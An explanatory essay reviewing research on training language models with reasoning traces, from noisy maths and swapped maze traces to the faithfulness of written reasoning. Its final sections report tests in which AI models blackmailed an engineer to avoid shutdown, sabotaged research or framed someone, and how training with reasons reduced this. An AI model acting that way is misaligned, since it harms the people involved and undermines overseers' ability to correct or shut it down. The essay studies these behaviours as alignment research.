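Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of each step hardly does. The number of examples was the same throughout, so it can't explain the differences.

The collapse when every digit was random doesn't fit that conclusion. The cloning loss may explain it. If 70% of the digits are random, the original digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), while each of the other nine appears about 7% of the time. The best-fitting student would still give the original digit the highest probability. Once all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the student can't learn which one was the original. The students may therefore have learned correct arithmetic from noisy examples, which is less surprising than learning to reason from wrong arithmetic.

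The student could also do a lot of maths before this training. It probably learned from the traces mainly to check its work and try another approach, which a trace can show even if it ends in a wrong answer.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average. Removing 50% of the "wait" sentences gave a higher score (65.9%) than removing 20% (62.3%), which makes little sense unless chance can move the average by three or four points. We therefore can't be sure that wrong answers did any harm. Shuffling, deleting or replacing all the steps lowered the score by at least 10 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

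A student can copy the form of reasoning without its function, for example by learning that "Wait" is common without learning what the word is for. Over 92% of responses from the students trained on shuffled steps began with a word or phrase for reconsidering, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

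Deleting the steps left a worked solution, but training on these solutions made the student perform worse than it had before any training. Li and colleagues found the same with short textbook-style solutions, which lowered the score on one test from 84.8% to 70.4%, while the long traces raised it to 89.2%. These comparisons don't control for length, since the short solutions contain far less text. But length alone doesn't make the traces helpful, because replacing the steps kept them about as long and did even more damage.

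*Hint Tuning* (2026) makes a stronger claim for training on wrong answers. Its students scored 50.0% on a competition test after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces, and 43.3% after training on only the 421 that ended correctly. However, the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. Filtering also removed many long attempts at hard problems, and losing those may have lowered the score more than losing the mistakes did. Li and colleagues compared sets of equal size and found no advantage for wrong answers.

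### Directions for a different maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on traces unrelated to the problem. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid because a program can check every step of a search through a maze.

The traces came from A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. It gives each cell it might explore a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The trace lists each cell when the program finds it and again when it explores it.

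The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct search traces and solutions. Others learned from the same mazes and solutions, but each maze came with the search trace of a different maze. A third group saw only the solutions. The table gives the share of 1,000 new mazes that each model solved.

| Training mazes | Traces | Same kind of maze | Open, cave-like mazes |
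|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The comparison between correct and swapped traces is unusually fair, because both training sets contained the same mazes, traces and solutions, only paired differently. The comparison with no traces is less fair because, although the number of mazes was the same, a trace can add thousands of tokens to each example.

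A model that always sees irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, swapping only some of the traces made the models worse, and swapping all of them brought accuracy back up. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. This is plausible because a model that sees a mixture can't easily tell which traces to rely on.

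It is less clear why a search of the wrong maze should be so much better than nothing. It still shows how to move between neighbouring cells, so it may teach the model how mazes work. Writing a long trace also gives the model more computation before it has to answer, which it might use in ways that don't show in the text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even the models trained on correct traces had not fully learned the search. When a model trained on corridors was given an empty grid, where it only needed to walk to the goal, it succeeded 5 times out of 100. It often kept writing until it ran out of space.

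Further training by reward improved the answers but not always the reasoning. The model trained on correct traces for mazes with randomly placed walls solved 89.1% of such mazes afterward, up from 56.2%. But the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### When the steps do matter

Swapped traces did much worse in school maths. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. They trained small, 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. In some traces, they scrambled the words of the opening sentences and left the rest unchanged.

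| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so swapped traces were almost useless on long problems. Models with swapped traces had a higher average score over the training range, 81.7%, only because many of those problems were short. Models with no traces scored 87.6% on the same range.

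The models therefore needed relevant intermediate steps to solve long problems, but those steps did not have to form a perfect derivation. Models trained on traces with 30% of the sentences scrambled never wrote a valid trace, yet they did far better than models trained without traces.

Swapped traces may have done so little harm in mazes because the solution to a maze is a list of moves, so a model can work some of it out while writing it. The answer to a maths problem is a single number, which leaves no room for working once the trace has ended. This difference doesn't explain why swapped traces worked better than no traces.

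Puduppully and colleagues also ran a test that resembles overimitation. They trained models on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On new problems with 15 operations, these models worked out an average of 2.45 unneeded quantities per problem, out of an average of 2.66. Models trained on traces without needless steps almost never added any.

A model can skip needless steps without knowing which steps matter. Every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain, so "work out what the question needs" and "work towards the end of the chain" produced the same trace. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the models sometimes carried on past it, which is a mild form of causal confusion. In the harder version of this test, 9.6% of correct answers included a needless step, compared with 1.3% for the usual question. Over 90% of correct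 answers still included only the steps the question required, so the models had learned more than to work towards the end of the chain.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model trained on traces that always changed a string of letters twice. When the task was to change AABD only once, the right answer was NNOQ. The model wrote NNOQ in its working but kept going, padding the working to the usual length, and then answered AABD.

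People read reasoning traces to check how a model reached its answer, so it matters whether a correct answer comes with a valid trace. In the maths experiment, the models trained only on correct traces nearly always gave valid traces for familiar problems. But on problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those invalid traces had no mistakes in grammar or arithmetic, and a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

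### What if the model stops writing the steps?

Writing out reasoning takes time and computing power, so researchers have tried to train models to give the same answers without it. Similarly, a cook who has scaled her jam recipe many times knows how much sugar seven jars need without working it out.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using slow methods that involved writing extra text. They kept the answers that came out consistently, discarded the working, and trained the same model on the questions and answers.

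One task was to join the last letters of several words. The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After it was trained on the answers it reached by rephrasing, it got 98.0% right without rephrasing. Not all of this gain came from rephrasing, because training the model on its own filtered direct answers raised the score to 69.5%.

The method failed on school maths. The model scored 52.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. After training, it scored only 7.1% when it answered directly, no better than the 7.6% it scored without training when shown eight sample answers. About 43% of the training answers were wrong, which probably lowered the score, but the researchers suspect that maths needs a different kind of reasoning from their other tasks.

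Removing the steps gradually can work better. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained small models to keep a running total that resets to zero at a certain number, as a clock does at 12. The models first learned to write the total after every addition. The researchers then removed these intermediate totals from the training examples one at a time.

Models trained only on the final totals failed. Models that had started with the steps often learned to give the final total directly, almost perfectly on familiar sequences. But they did worse on sequences with unusually large or small totals, and their performance on these fell further as the researchers removed more steps. Models that still wrote every step had little trouble with such sequences.

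Addition on a seven-hour clock, where totals wrap around to 0 after 6, shows what may go wrong. If a model adds 25 random numbers from 0 to 6, the sum before wrapping is usually between 55 and 95, although it could be anything from 0 to 150. A model that adds all the numbers at once gets little practice with sums outside the usual range. A model that writes the clock total after each addition only ever adds two numbers below seven, so an unusual sum makes no difference to it.

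Showing intermediate steps temporarily can still make a hard task learnable. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a network to say whether an odd number of certain digits were 1s, without telling it which digits counted. If 12 of 25 digits count, there are 5,200,300 possible sets, and the final answer reveals almost nothing about which is right. If the network is also given the answer after the first relevant digit, then after the second, and so on, it has to find only one new digit at each step. The researchers gradually removed these intermediate answers, and the network learned to do without them, whereas training on final answers alone failed.

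Researchers proved that a simplified model can still give the right answer on every possible input after its written steps are removed, so losing accuracy on unfamiliar problems is common but not inevitable. They also found that training on a mixture of short and long traces could produce a single model that can either answer directly or write out its steps. A user could then ask for the steps when a problem looks unusual.

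*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes a similar weakness in large language models. When they did sums without writing out the steps, they tended to chain the numbers together and ignore how the quantities were related. This works for "x is 5, and y is x plus 3" but fails for "y is 8 minus x", because the model must first work out the quantity it subtracts. Small models could learn proper step-by-step reasoning internally, but only if their training problems always gave the facts in order.

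A model can also lose its written reasoning by accident. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that reasoning models quickly stopped producing complete traces when researchers trained them further on ordinary examples that had no traces. Scores for final answers largely failed to reflect the change. Leaving parts of the training text out of the loss preserved much of the reasoning, so engineers don't necessarily need to write new traces for all their data.

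### Showing why an action is right

The reasons discussed so far have been steps towards an answer, but a model that acts for people may also need to know the purpose of an action. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested student models that learned to do tasks on websites from a teacher model's recorded actions. The teacher also produced written reasoning, in blocks of about 1,000 characters.

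Students trained with these notes completed 41.5% of the test tasks, compared with 33.6% for students trained without them. The notes gave students more text to train on, but extra text isn't enough to explain the benefit, because students trained with shortened notes did worse than students trained with none. They completed 31.0% of the tasks when each note was cut off at 500 characters, and 26.8% when it was cut off at 250. The notes probably included both working and purposes, and we can't tell from this test which helped.

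The clearest comparison between training on good behaviour alone and training on good behaviour with reasons comes from Anthropic. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional tests, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this in its Claude models. The researchers measured how often a model gave in to the temptation to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

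Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to a temptation in the test 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%, even though the transcripts closely resembled the test.

They then had the model write new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts also behaved well, but it more often discussed the ethics of its choice. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

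The number of examples doesn't explain the difference. The researchers got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the comparisons. They don't report matching the length of the transcripts, and the explanations may well have made some transcripts longer.

The instructions may also have changed what the AI did, as well as the reasons it gave. In one example written without the instructions, the AI simply analysed the situation and got on with its task. In one written with them, it planned to document the problem, state its objections and go through the proper channels, though neither AI gave in. Researchers could separate the effects by borrowing the design of the maze experiment, keeping every good action but swapping the explanations between transcripts. If the model improved just as much, the content of the reasons would matter less than it seems.

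### Does the lesson carry over?

A model that has learned why an action is right should do better in situations its training didn't cover. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues made a dataset in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI advised them. The AI faced no temptation itself and took no action, so the examples were quite unlike the situations used to test the model.

Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptation. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of tests for misbehaviour. A larger dataset can't explain the better results, because the advice dataset was much smaller.

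The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The trained model gave in 19% of the time without this rewriting and about 1% of the time with it. The rewriting may have improved both the reasons and the recommendations, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

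Direct practice seems to carry over less well to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

The researchers also tried teaching the principles directly. They argue that nobody can train a model on every situation it might face, and that "the model must learn why that behavior makes sense". They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well for good reasons. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training by reward.

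This comparison doesn't hold data constant, because the model with the 65% rate was trained on no extra documents. A better control would be a model trained on the same amount of extra text about something else. It is also unclear whether the stories helped because they gave reasons. Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

A model might learn to recite a principle without acting on it. Models that knew more about the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence against this. But the models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", so they hadn't fully adopted the principles as their own.

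More varied training can also help, even without any reasons. The researchers took ordinary chats in which a user asked for something harmful, varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools the AI did not need. Training on these chats led to a small but significant improvement on the temptation tests. Most of Claude's earlier safety training used chats without tools, so the model may have learned to behave well only in that setting. Adding unused tools makes the absence of tools a less reliable cue for when to behave well, much as hiding the brake light stops a driving model from relying on it.
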